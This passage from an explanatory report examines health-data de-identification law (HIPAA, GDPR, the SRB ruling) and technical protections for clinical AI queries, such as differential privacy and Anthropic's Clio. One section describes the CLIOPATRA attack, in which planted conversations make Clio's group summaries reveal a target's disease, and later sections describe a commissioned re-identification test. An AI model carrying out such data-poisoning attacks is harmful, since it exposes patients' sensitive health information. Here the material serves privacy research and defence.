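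European law asks which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used, so its threshold moves as identification gets cheaper. Lermen and colleagues' program, which matched forum users to their real names, cost between $1 and $4 per attempt. Few people would have paid an investigator to do the same work by hand, but at that price a search may well meet the legal test, at least against someone with a public profile. Running the program on a million conversations would still cost $1 million to $4 million, so cost is a stronger barrier to searching a whole log than to identifying one person in it.

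### Which holders HIPAA binds

The two HIPAA methods matter only to organizations that HIPAA covers. The main group, which HHS calls covered entities, consists of health plans, clearinghouses (which process billing data for others) and health care providers that conduct certain standard transactions electronically, such as billing insurers. The Privacy Rule also applies to their business associates.

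The legal status of a lab report can depend on who holds it. In the hospital's system it is protected health information, and it remains so when a contractor stores it for the hospital. If the patient downloads it and uploads it to a consumer chatbot, the chatbot's owner is generally neither a covered entity nor a business associate, so HIPAA does not protect that copy, even if her name is at the top.

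Removing identifiers is only one way health data can lose HIPAA's protection. Patients' own records also lose it when patients share them with a recipient the law doesn't cover, and those records reveal far more than de-identified data.

### Records that patients upload

In July 2026, OpenAI rolled out Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space where users can share their medical records, according to CBS News's *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). CBS News reported that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT for health advice each week. In Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026), law professor Glenn Cohen warned that sharing medical records with AI can expose people to new risks.

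A patient who uses a service like this gives her records to a company that is not working for her hospital. HIPAA then does not require anyone to remove anything from them, so neither of its de-identification methods applies. Her protection comes from the company's promises, the settings she chooses and other laws.

Privacy settings help only people who find them. In Swenson and Sanders's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (2026), Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, says that most AI tools let users keep their data out of training, but that users have to be vigilant. Swenson and Sanders also recall that in the summer of 2025, people found private ChatGPT conversations on a public website through Google. The users had not realized their conversations were there.

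The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, can pursue companies that break their privacy promises. In a 2012 report on consumer privacy, it set out its own test for when data no longer count as linked to a person. The company must take reasonable steps to de-identify the data, publicly promise not to re-identify them, and prohibit recipients by contract from trying to re-identify them.

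Some states have added their own laws. California prohibits re-identifying patient data de-identified under HIPAA, with some exceptions. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers consumer health data that HIPAA does not, and its definition of de-identified data closely follows the FTC's test. The FTC's test places duties on whoever receives the data, which Safe Harbor does not. HHS lets a hospital ask recipients to promise not to re-identify patients, but does not require the hospital to ask.

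In Europe, by contrast, the GDPR applies to whoever processes the data, whether a hospital or a chatbot company. A medical record therefore remains personal data when a patient in Spain uploads it to a chatbot.

### When a vendor may reuse doctors' questions

Under HIPAA, doctors' questions to AI models differ from patients' because most doctors are covered entities or work for one. Whether an AI company may reuse a doctor's question depends on what the text contained when the company received it and on what the contract allows.

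| What the doctor sends | Contract with the company | What the company may do under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Text that identifies the patient | An agreement that authorizes de-identification | De-identify the text, then reuse the result freely |
| Text that identifies the patient | An agreement that does not authorize it | Use the text only as the agreement permits |
| Text that identifies the patient | None | Nothing gives it authority to de-identify the text, and the doctor has probably broken the rule |
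| Text already de-identified | Any, or none | Reuse it freely |

An AI company that is allowed to de-identify patient data could then train a model on the de-identified data, publish them or sell them without the patients' permission. The clause that authorizes de-identification is therefore one of the most important in any contract between a hospital and an AI company. A hospital that wants a chatbot but doesn't want its patients' cases to become training data can refuse that clause, if it has the bargaining power.

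The third row is less clear than it looks. A company becomes a business associate by working with patient data for a covered entity, so it might qualify without signing anything. The company could reply that it told doctors not to send identifying information.

Safe Harbor's condition about actual knowledge is also weaker when the vendor does the de-identifying. The doctor in Query B may know that the local paper wrote about her patient, but the vendor receives only the text of the question and has no reason to have read the paper. The vendor can therefore meet the condition because it doesn't know about the article, when the hospital could not.

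The company could also leave the doctors' names in the log, since Safe Harbor does not require their removal. A reader could then connect the patient in Query A with a particular clinic. The time of each question might stay too, because the rule bars dates tied to the patient, such as admission and test dates, and it is unclear whether the date of a doctor's question counts as one.

### One set of data, two legal answers

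The European test, unlike a list of identifiers, leaves open who must be able to identify the patient. The EU's highest court addressed this question on September 4, 2025, in a dispute about a failed bank.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, handled the failure of Banco Popular Español in 2017. It invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, then sent some of the comments, in pseudonymized form, to the advisory firm Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, agreed with them. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

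The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarizes three findings:

1. Personal opinions relate to the people who hold them. The lower court should not have required the EDPS to examine the content, purpose or effects of the comments first.
2. Pseudonymized data are not personal data in all cases and for everyone. Depending on the circumstances, replacing names can prevent anyone but the original holder from identifying the person.
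3. The original holder's duty to inform people depends on whether that holder can identify them when it collects the data. It does not matter whether the recipient can.

The court sent the case back to the lower court. The judgment interprets the regulation that binds EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. A note in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, describes the judgment as explicitly confirming the "relative" approach, in which the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another.

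If a European hospital replaces Mr. Keller's name with a code, keeps the key and sends his note to an AI company, the note is still personal data for the hospital. Whether it is also personal data for the company depends on whether the company could reasonably identify him. If the note describes him as a retired island ferry captain, and an ordinary web search for that description turns up one man, removing his name does little to prevent identification.

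The third finding matters more in daily practice because the hospital would have to tell Mr. Keller that an outside company receives his data, even if the company could never identify him. Under HIPAA, a hospital that removed the listed identifiers could send the note without telling him.

The court's view of opinions also matters for query logs. A doctor's question often contains the doctor's own judgment of a case, so a log entry can be personal data about the doctor as well as the patient, and could still identify the doctor after the patient is de-identified.

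European regulators have been revising their advice to reflect the ruling. According to the law firm Covington's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, adopted draft guidelines on July 7, 2026, to update a 2014 opinion. The consultation ran until October 30. Covington finds the draft still cautious but more structured and practical than the earlier opinion. IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's regulator, confirms that the draft takes the SRB judgment into account.

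### When a trained model is anonymous

A model trained on personal data does not always fall outside the legal definition of personal data, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Ireland's data protection authority had asked the board about this in September 2024. If such models were always outside the definition, developers would have been free of the GDPR once training ended.

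It reasoned that a model's parameters can "absorb" information about people, even though nobody could open the file and read a record. Some models can't be anonymous at all, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. For models not designed to reveal personal data, regulators have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

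- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident

Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. The European Data Protection Board also notes that data extracted from a model may be inaccurate, because the model can produce a statistical guess about a person. This is a sensible precaution, since a wrong diagnosis attached to a real name can also harm that person.

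Ronaghi and colleagues' model, which repeated patients' notes when given names and visit details, would almost certainly fail this test. Stibbe and colleagues' model, trained on coded records without names, is much more likely to pass. But it still showed slight memorization, and the EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", just as HHS gives none for "very small".

Me-LLaMA is a harder case because the hospital notes it reproduced were already de-identified. Those passages are personal data only if someone could reasonably link them to a patient. Nobody could do that for most patients, but a passage about an island ferry might be enough to identify someone.

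Developers have to supply the evidence. The EDPB lists steps they can document, including limiting the personal data they collect, making the data less identifiable, and testing how well the model resists attacks. Results from held-out patients and planted canaries are this kind of evidence.

If a developer trains a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, regulators may have to consider whether the unlawful training makes its later use unlawful too. If the developer can show that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach should not change that. Developers therefore have a good reason to prevent memorization. However, patients whose records a company misused could see it go on profiting from the model, although regulators could still penalize the training itself.

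The EDPB did not analyze the GDPR's special rules for sensitive data, a category that includes health data. It did cite a 2023 Court of Justice judgment against Meta on data that a company collects together and can't separate. Under that judgment, if the set contains even one sensitive item, the ban on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set unless an exception applies. A general chatbot's log almost certainly contains health questions, so a company that can't separate them from the rest may have to treat the whole log as sensitive.

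US guidance is much less detailed. The HHS document on de-identification does not discuss trained models. Text that meets Safe Harbor is outside HIPAA, so the Privacy Rule does not restrict a model trained on it. The rule might apply to a model trained on identified notes, because it protects identifiable information "in any form or medium", which could arguably include parameters that reproduce patients' names.

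### The proposal to change the European definition

In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing part of the SRB ruling into the GDPR. Under the proposal, data would not be personal for one organization merely because another could identify the person they describe. The Commission also wanted the power to set criteria for adequate pseudonymization.

The EDPB and the EDPS objected to both ideas in a joint opinion. According to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they argued that a definition should state what personal data is, "instead of what it is not". They also thought the Commission should not decide when pseudonymized data stop being personal, because that decision determines the law's scope. *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes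 the change as making the question subjective.

Companies wanted the change. In March 2026, the Business Federations from the D9+ countries (2026) wrote to EU institutions on behalf of business groups in 11 countries, including Ireland, Spain and Poland. Member states had just circulated a draft that dropped the new definition and the Commission's new power. The federations said these removals risked undermining some of the package's most important simplifications.

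EU member states agreed their negotiating stance on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The stance keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that new wording would clarify pseudonymization and when a person counts as identifiable. An earlier working paper from the Council of the EU shows one way to do this. It would move the phrase about means reasonably likely to be used from the preamble into the binding text, and have the EDPB issue an opinion on when pseudonymization prevents others from identifying someone.

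The European Parliament must agree on its position before negotiations on the final text can begin, and it had not done so by late October. In the meantime, the current definition and the SRB ruling still apply.

Another part of the package could matter more for clinical queries. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the member states' text would make it lawful to process personal data "in the context of AI" without consent in nearly all cases. If so, a query log could be used for training even if it counted as personal data. The group campaigns against such changes, and its summary leaves out the separate rules for sensitive data. White and The Brussels Times report that the member states added safeguards to a proposed exception that would let developers use sensitive data in AI. How much those safeguards would protect patients depends on the final wording.

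### The tests applied

The table shows how each test applies to the two invented queries, a log, and a model. The answers in the European column are judgments about how a regulator would probably reason.

| Data | Safe Harbor | Expert Determination | European test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | De-identified as typed | De-identified; even a reader who knows the region has a 1 in 350 guess | Probably anonymous for the AI company, but personal for a hospital that can trace the question to his chart |
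| Query B | De-identified, unless the holder knows of news coverage or a similar clue | Depends on the recipient; an expert might widen her age range or withhold the query | Personal for anyone who could find her with a cheap search |
| Log of doctors' questions | De-identified once patients' identifiers are gone, even if doctors' names remain | Depends on who gets the log and how the holder limits access | Personal for the company, which knows the account holders; a coded copy may be anonymous for an outsider |
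| Trained model | No specific rule; outside HIPAA if the training text was de-identified | An expert could test what the model repeats | Anonymous only if the likelihood of extraction and of disclosure through queries is insignificant |

All three tests would let the AI company treat Query A as anonymous, which fits the evidence. They give different answers for Query B and the log, where the risk depends on facts outside the text. The judge who ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations treated de-identification as one safeguard alongside sampling and a protective order. That approach is closer to Expert Determination than to a fixed list of identifiers to remove.

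### The dispute over lists

Supporters of a list can argue that it is easy to apply. A clerk can delete 18 kinds of identifier from a spreadsheet without training in statistics, and two clerks with the same spreadsheet will usually produce the same file. The hospital can then tell whether it has followed the rule.

Rules that hospitals can apply without an expert also help research. HHS explains that de-identification supports studies that compare treatments or assess policies by combining large data sets from many sources. If every hospital needed an expert first, small and rural hospitals would probably contribute the least, and their patients would be missing from the results. The best direct test of Safe Harbor records found two correct matches among about 15,000 patients, so the list seems to have provided these benefits with little risk of re-identification.

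But that evidence comes from tables of demographic and billing data, and clinical queries are text. HHS warns that narratives about a patient's history or lifestyle can provide context that "readily allows for patient identification". The certainty that a list provides is also mainly for the hospital. A doctor can be sure that Query B passes even though the patient has an 87 percent chance of being the only match in her region.

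Critics also object that a list decides once, at release, whether data count as identifiable, while methods for matching data to people keep improving. Hospitals must check three-digit ZIP codes against current census figures, and in the 2000 census 17 of these areas had too few people. The list has no similar adjustment for diagnoses or search tools. Expert Determination goes only a little further. When an expert's time-limited finding expires, the hospital must have future releases checked again, but HHS does not consider data already released to be inadequately protected.

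HIPAA generally does not apply to strangers who re-identify records, even though they are the people patients most need protection from, because they are neither covered entities nor business associates.

Defenders of a fixed standard can reply that a moving one has drawbacks too. A researcher who lawfully obtained anonymous data in 2026 might find in 2030 that better software had turned them into personal data, and have no practical way to contact the patients. A commentator in digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB* welcomes the EDPB's contextual approach but considers it too burdensome to simplify anything for organizations. European regulators also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, even if the data in them now count as personal.

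The reply is a convincing reason to keep a simple test for simple data, but a less convincing reason to end every duty once the data pass it. A legislature could keep the 18 items for the doctor at the bedside and still forbid recipients to re-identify anyone, as California does. This would give the woman in Query B a legal claim against a stranger who tried to identify her, at no loss to the man in Query A.

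## Protections that do not rely on a list of identifiers

A ban on re-identification would help the woman in Query B only after someone had tried to find her. Doctors, hospitals and AI companies can also make her harder to find by acting before the query leaves the doctor's phone, while the company stores it, when the company trains a model on it, and when outsiders ask to see it.

### Asking a less specific question

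The easiest protection is to say less about the patient. Besides giving the man's age less precisely, the doctor in Query A could ask only which drug to add in type 2 diabetes with stage 3 kidney disease. The doctor in Query B could ask for the usual first treatments for the condition and the precautions for each, without describing a patient.

| Version of the question | People who fit | What the answer loses |
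|---|---|---|
| Query A as typed | 350 in the region | Nothing |
| Query A, "man in his fifties" | About 3,500 in the region | Very little |
| Query A, diseases only | About 30,000 in the region | Advice that depends on age |
| Query B as typed | 24 in the US | Nothing |
| Query B, "woman of childbearing age" | About 150 in the US | Very little |
| Query B, condition only | About 680 in the US | Advice matched to the patient |

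The new figures for Query A are rough. The second row applies the rates of disease at 58 to all men in their fifties. The third is based on the assumptions that the region has 1.5 million adults, that 12 percent of them have type 2 diabetes, and that 17 percent of those with diabetes have stage 3 kidney disease.

Some details have to stay. If the man were 85 and frail, a drug that can push blood sugar too low would be more dangerous for him, so the doctor should say he is in his eighties. Stage 3 kidney disease covers a wide range of kidney function, and doctors generally avoid starting metformin, the most common diabetes drug, in the lower half of that range. "Lower half of stage 3" would be specific enough without the exact test result.

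Blurring details does the most harm when the doctor doesn't know the diagnosis, because a detail that seems irrelevant, such as a recent trip or a hobby involving birds, may be the clue that points to it. In Siden and colleagues' trials, physicians who gave the chatbot less information did no measurably worse, but the trials used a small number of test cases.

Blurring also can't remove the name of the disease from Query B. If the doctor's account shows the region, the disease and region together narrow the query to about four patients, even if the doctor writes little else.

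### Letting software rewrite the case

A doctor who pastes a whole note is unlikely to edit it line by line. A program could rewrite the note instead, changing the patient's life story as well as the listed identifiers. Lim and Kim (2026), in *Anonpsy*, built such a program for psychiatric cases, which are full of distinctive events. It works in three steps:

1. A language model turns the story into a diagram of symptoms, diagnoses, treatments and their timing.
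2. The program changes the patient's age, test results and the circumstances of each symptom, but keeps the order of events and the links between them. A new age must still fit the diagnosis.
3. The model writes a new story from the altered diagram.

For comparison, the same language model also rewrote each case directly, with careful instructions to change identifying details and then check its own work. For each of ten cases, five psychiatrists read the original and then both rewritten versions. They rated each version's risk of re-identification from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly recognize the patient. The average was 1.54 for the new program and 2.80 for direct rewriting. In 41 of 50 comparisons, the psychiatrists found the directly rewritten version closer to the original.

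Both versions seemed to preserve the diagnosis. Psychiatrists judged the stated diagnosis consistent with the case 90 percent of the time for the new program's versions and 96 percent for the originals. The difference was not statistically significant, but ten cases are too few to rule out a real loss.

These are opinions about risk, and nobody tried to find a real patient. The cases came from a textbook, so they were tidier than hospital notes. Lim and Kim report one failure that matters for Query B. Two psychiatrists gave a rewritten case a 3 because it kept a diagnosis of Lyme disease, which is rare in psychiatric practice, and said that clinicians often remember such cases by the diagnosis.

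The answer to a rewritten case may also not fit the real patient. The program replaces test results with others that have the same clinical interpretation, but a small change within stage 3 kidney disease could still cross the threshold for starting metformin. Rewriting is safer for notes that researchers will study in bulk than for a question about one patient's treatment.

Programs that only delete identifiers can damage the facts too. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, tested several on 204 Canadian referral letters and 2,000 American discharge summaries. For some of the programs, they sampled 500 wrong removals per collection and had a computer scientist and a physician judge whether each had changed the clinical meaning. For the language model Llama 3.3, 89 of the 500 removals from the letters had changed the meaning, as had 252 of the 500 from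 the summaries. Physicians rated about three-quarters of these changes as serious.

Those figures make the language model look worse than it was on the letters, because it removed far fewer words by mistake. If each sampled removal was one word, the model made about 430 harmful changes across all the letters, or two per letter, while two older tools each made more than 800. On the discharge summaries, it made about 13 per summary, roughly as many as one older tool and three times as many as another. A doctor can catch such errors by rereading a three-line query before sending it, but probably won't check a three-page note.

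### What the service keeps

Once a query arrives, the company can limit the damage by keeping less. Under zero retention, it doesn't store the text after answering. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) mentions that Anthropic has customers on such terms. Short retention also helps. The average OpenEvidence user asked about 285 questions in 30 months, so a service that deleted everything after 30 days would hold only about ten per user at a time, leaving a thief or a court far less to combine.

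When a company deletes its logs, doctors lose their past conversations, and the company can't go back to investigate a harmful answer. The *JAMA* study of 271 million questions would have been impossible without a log. Even with zero retention, the company still receives the text, and a court can order it to start keeping what it would normally delete, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

A company that needs the text can store it apart from the account, with no code connecting them. A reader then couldn't tell that a question about psoriasis and another about glaucoma came from the same doctor. Recording only the month of each query would hide the week of the visit. But the company could no longer find a patient's chats if she asked it to delete them. The details within a long conversation would still be stored together, and two separate questions about Query B's disease would point to the same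 few women even without an account number.

### Running the model inside the hospital

A hospital can avoid sending queries to an outside company by running a model on its own computers. Lim and Kim did their rewriting this way, using an openly available 120-billion-parameter model on one machine with four high-end graphics processors. That setup is expensive for a small clinic but affordable for a large hospital, which would also need staff to maintain it.

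The hospital may have to accept a weaker model. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (Miranda, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial model, GPT-4o, with four open models at finding identifiers in intensive care notes. GPT-4o found 569 of 879 identifiers, and the best open model found 499. Another open model, MedGemma, found 495 and made 399 wrong removals, compared with 4,848 for GPT-4o. The best open models were not far behind on this task, though finding identifiers is a different skill from answering clinical questions.

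A hospital that runs its own model holds both the query log and the visit records, which together could identify the man in Query A. A thief could steal both, and a curious employee could browse the log, so the hospital still needs to limit how long it keeps queries. Local models also do not protect patients who use chatbots at home, or doctors who prefer to use a chatbot app on their phones.

### Studying conversations in groups

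AI companies want to know what people ask, and they can learn a lot without anyone reading the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio, Anthropic's system for doing this, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in four steps:

1. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. A program groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few accounts or conversations.
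3. A model writes a title and a short description for each group, again without private details.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated checker flagged text that could identify a person or a small group. It flagged about 10 percent of the original conversations, 1.5 percent of the summaries, and none of the group descriptions. The checker was 98 percent accurate on a separate set of 1,237 examples. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

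The minimum group size is especially useful for the woman in Query B. Few people ask about her disease, so her question would either be dropped or become part of a broad group such as "treatment of rare metabolic disorders". The same rule makes Clio a poor tool for studying rare diseases or noticing a new side effect in a handful of patients, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't find rare patterns.

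Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because its output is free text. Tamkin and colleagues warn that a private detail might get through several steps if the models all miss it, and that a description might reveal something sensitive about a whole community. The original conversations also stay in Anthropic's log, where a small number of employees can open them for limited purposes, such as enforcing the company's rules.

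Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an outsider could attack such a system. The attacker knows a person's age, sex and at least one symptom, and wants to learn their disease. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the person's, so that the system groups them with the person's own and reveals the disease in its published description of the group. The researchers tested this on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats mixed with real conversations from a public collection.

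With 1,000 conversations, one known symptom and models Clio wasn't designed for, the attack revealed the disease in up to 65 percent of the medical chats, and its answers were almost never wrong. With Anthropic's models, it revealed the disease in 17 percent. In a larger test with 100,000 conversations, Anthropic's models and five known symptoms, the rate was 2 percent. In those last cases, someone guessing from the symptoms alone would have been right about half the time.

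Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes a study's dates only afterward, samples randomly from a very large number of conversations, and has staff review the descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers now help design these studies, so those researchers or people they know could know when and how to plant conversations.

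Sampling seems to be the most important of Anthropic's defenses. If a study takes 1 conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 50,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample, and the target's conversation would have a 0.1 percent chance of being included. Sampling protects less when a study covers a narrow subject, such as health questions in one language, because the study would take a larger share of the relevant conversations.

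### The differential privacy guarantee

Differential privacy replaces these layers of precaution with a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. The computation could be a table of statistics or the training of a model. Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, describe the version used in training. Take two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training method A is differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes S,

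Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability. In words, adding or removing one record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. δ covers rare failures of the limit and should be less than 1 divided by the number of records.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Query B was in a model's training data. The table shows how far the model could raise that estimate in the worst case, ignoring δ.

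| ε | An outcome can become at most | The attacker's 50% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times as likely | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times as likely | 73% |
| 4 | 55 times as likely | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 times as likely | 99.97% |

With a privacy budget of 8, the formula alone guarantees almost no protection. Real attacks usually reveal much less than the worst case allows, so training with this budget can still reduce memorization in practice, but researchers have to show that with tests.

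Differentially private training changes each adjustment of the model's parameters in two ways:

1. The program calculates separately how each record would change the parameters. If a record's change is larger than a fixed limit, the program shrinks it to the limit. This is called clipping.
2. The program adds up the clipped changes and adds random noise, scaled to the limit, before adjusting the parameters.

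Clipping limits how much any single record can contribute, and the noise hides contributions of that size. Suppose the limit is 1 and the noise is typically about 50. If 10,000 records show that doctors prescribe metformin for diabetes, their combined contribution can reach 10,000, and the noise hardly affects it. Query B can contribute at most 1, which the noise hides.

The main drawback follows from the same arithmetic. If 20 records describe the woman's disease, together they contribute at most 20, so the noise also hides much of what the model could have learned about treating it. A company can avoid some of this loss by training on published medical literature in the ordinary way and applying differential privacy only to patients' data.

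The guarantee holds however the finished model is used, so an attacker can't weaken it by asking more questions. But it weakens when a company trains repeatedly on the same data. Twelve monthly models, each with a privacy budget of 1, could have a combined budget of up to 12.

Differential privacy also doesn't hide general facts. If a model learns from thousands of patients that repeated falls often go with heavy drinking, it can still guess that a particular man who keeps falling drinks heavily. It may not reassure him that the guess would be almost the same without his record.

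### One record or one patient

The formula protects one record, so the protection depends on what counts as a record. In *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), one record is one chest X-ray, so a patient with five X-rays in the training data has five records. The paper's guarantee also covers only the 263,424 parameters that the researchers trained. They left the rest of the model unchanged.

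For someone with several records, the worst-case budget is the budget for one record multiplied by the number of records, and the allowance δ grows too. The patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' training data had an average of 14 notes each. With a budget of 1 per note, a patient with 14 notes would have a budget of 14, which would let an outcome become about 1.2 million times as likely.

A developer can fix this by treating everything about one patient as a single record and clipping it as a whole. The model then learns less from patients with long histories. The developer also has to know which notes belong to which patient, which is easy in a hospital but hard in a query log, because logs are organized by account. Protecting each account as a unit would cover a patient who asks about her own illness, or a doctor together with all the patients that doctor asks about. But if the woman in Query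 B sees three specialists who each ask about her, her case appears in three accounts, and her privacy budget is three times as large.

### Results on clinical text

Sarkar and colleagues trained three language models on 1,304 hospital notes, both with differential privacy, at budgets of 1, 4 and 8, and without it. They prompted each model with up to 100 key phrases from a note, with any identifiers removed, and had it write a new note. The table shows how many of the 1,304 notes had at least one real identifier reappear in the new note based on it.

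| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 27 | 32 | 30 | 29 |
| Llama 2 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 25 |
| GPT-2 Large | 15 | 20 | 28 | 49 |

Differential privacy clearly helped with GPT-2 but made no real difference with Llama 3.1. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that it is not enough on its own and that synthetic notes made with it don't meet HIPAA's standard. They suggest that the models had already learned many of the names and places in earlier training, and that a guarantee for whole notes does not protect individual words.

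Some of these leaks look like guesses. In one example, the prompt described a patient who "continues to work at Alaska" and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines", where the original note had "Alaska Air". Any model could have done this without seeing the note. The researchers did not run the same prompts on models that had never trained on the notes, so they can't say how many of the 27 were guesses. The collection also follows patients over time, so some names probably recur in several notes, and a guarantee for single notes doesn't cover that repetition.

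Earlier work on VaultGemma, a model trained with differential privacy from the start, provides better evidence of protection. Testers gave the model the first 50 tokens of training passages and found no detectable memorization of the next 50.

The loss of usefulness varied as much as the leakage. GPT-2's notes included 24 percent of the requested topics without differential privacy, but only 5 percent at a privacy budget of 1. Llama 3.1 lost nothing on this measure, with 19 percent before and 22 percent after differential privacy was added. These scores count matching words, and no clinician judged whether the notes were medically sound.

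*PrivMedChat* (2026) describes a medical chatbot that used differential privacy throughout fine-tuning. Quality fell only modestly, and the most private version did not differ significantly from a non-private one on two measures of similarity to reference answers. On questions about medical research, however, the private models leaned toward the most common answer. This is worrying because doctors often ask for help with patients who need an unusual answer. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), differential privacy also lowered two small models' accuracy on medical questions, but most of the drop came from fine-tuning itself.

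Developers can also apply differential privacy directly to text by randomly replacing each word with a similar one. Miranda and colleagues tried this on 102 Dutch intensive care notes, then trained a program to recognize drugs and disorders. The program scored 0.91 out of 1 when trained on the original notes, but below 0.2 when trained on notes altered with a privacy budget of 8. Even with a budget of 1,024, which is too large to guarantee meaningful privacy, the best score was 0.48. Having a language model remove identifiers first reduced the leakage, but the replacements still damaged the text.

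Differential privacy is unsuitable for a clinical query because it ensures that any one record has almost no effect on the result, and a doctor who sends Query A needs an answer that depends on that one query.

### Controlled access, contracts and trial attacks

A company or hospital that shares data can also choose who sees it. In 2026, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that the researchers wrote the questions and Anthropic ran them through Clio on about 250,000 conversations per group. Anthropic first tested each set of questions on public conversations. Its staff read every group description before giving it to the researchers, who never saw any conversations.

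This arrangement protects patients well, since researchers can't recognize someone in a text they never read, but it also prevents them from checking the descriptions against the conversations. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes overstates problems, and that it will report a fault in every conversation if the question requires one. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that faulty wording had made them misleading. A medical researcher counting reports of a side effect would face the same difficulty.

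When researchers need the records themselves, a contract can forbid them to identify anyone. HIPAA already relies on such an agreement for limited data sets, where the contract provides much of the protection that Safe Harbor gets from deleting identifiers. It gives the hospital grounds to sue and honest researchers a clear rule. But it doesn't bind a thief or a stranger who finds a leaked copy, and it is hard to enforce because a recipient can look up a name without leaving a trace.

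Before release, the holder can hire people to attempt re-identification. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London the group descriptions, two weeks and $1,000 of credit for using Claude. Anthropic based the attacker on the "motivated intruder", a standard from the UK's privacy regulator that means a competent person using any public source, and added access to the best available AI models. The attack would succeed if it linked a person to a conversation or revealed a sensitive fact about someone identifiable. Narrowing the candidates to a small group could also count, depending on the subject. Anthropic considers narrowing them to 20 people who like swimming much less serious than narrowing them to 20 who want advice on ending a relationship.

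The team identified nobody, but it linked one description to a popular open-source software project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially as a result. A rare drug name could survive in a medical description in the same way.

The result is good evidence of protection against a casual intruder. It is weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who plants conversations, because the team worked only from the finished descriptions. A hospital could run a more informative test because it knows who each record describes and can check every guess, as the hospital system did in the government's test of Safe Harbor data. For a trained model, testers can vary what the attacker knows, as Ronaghi and colleagues did.

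Test results go out of date as search tools improve and more patients' stories appear online. Anthropic plans to run the Imperial team's method on its future releases. Those tests won't help with the descriptions from the first three studies, which are already public.
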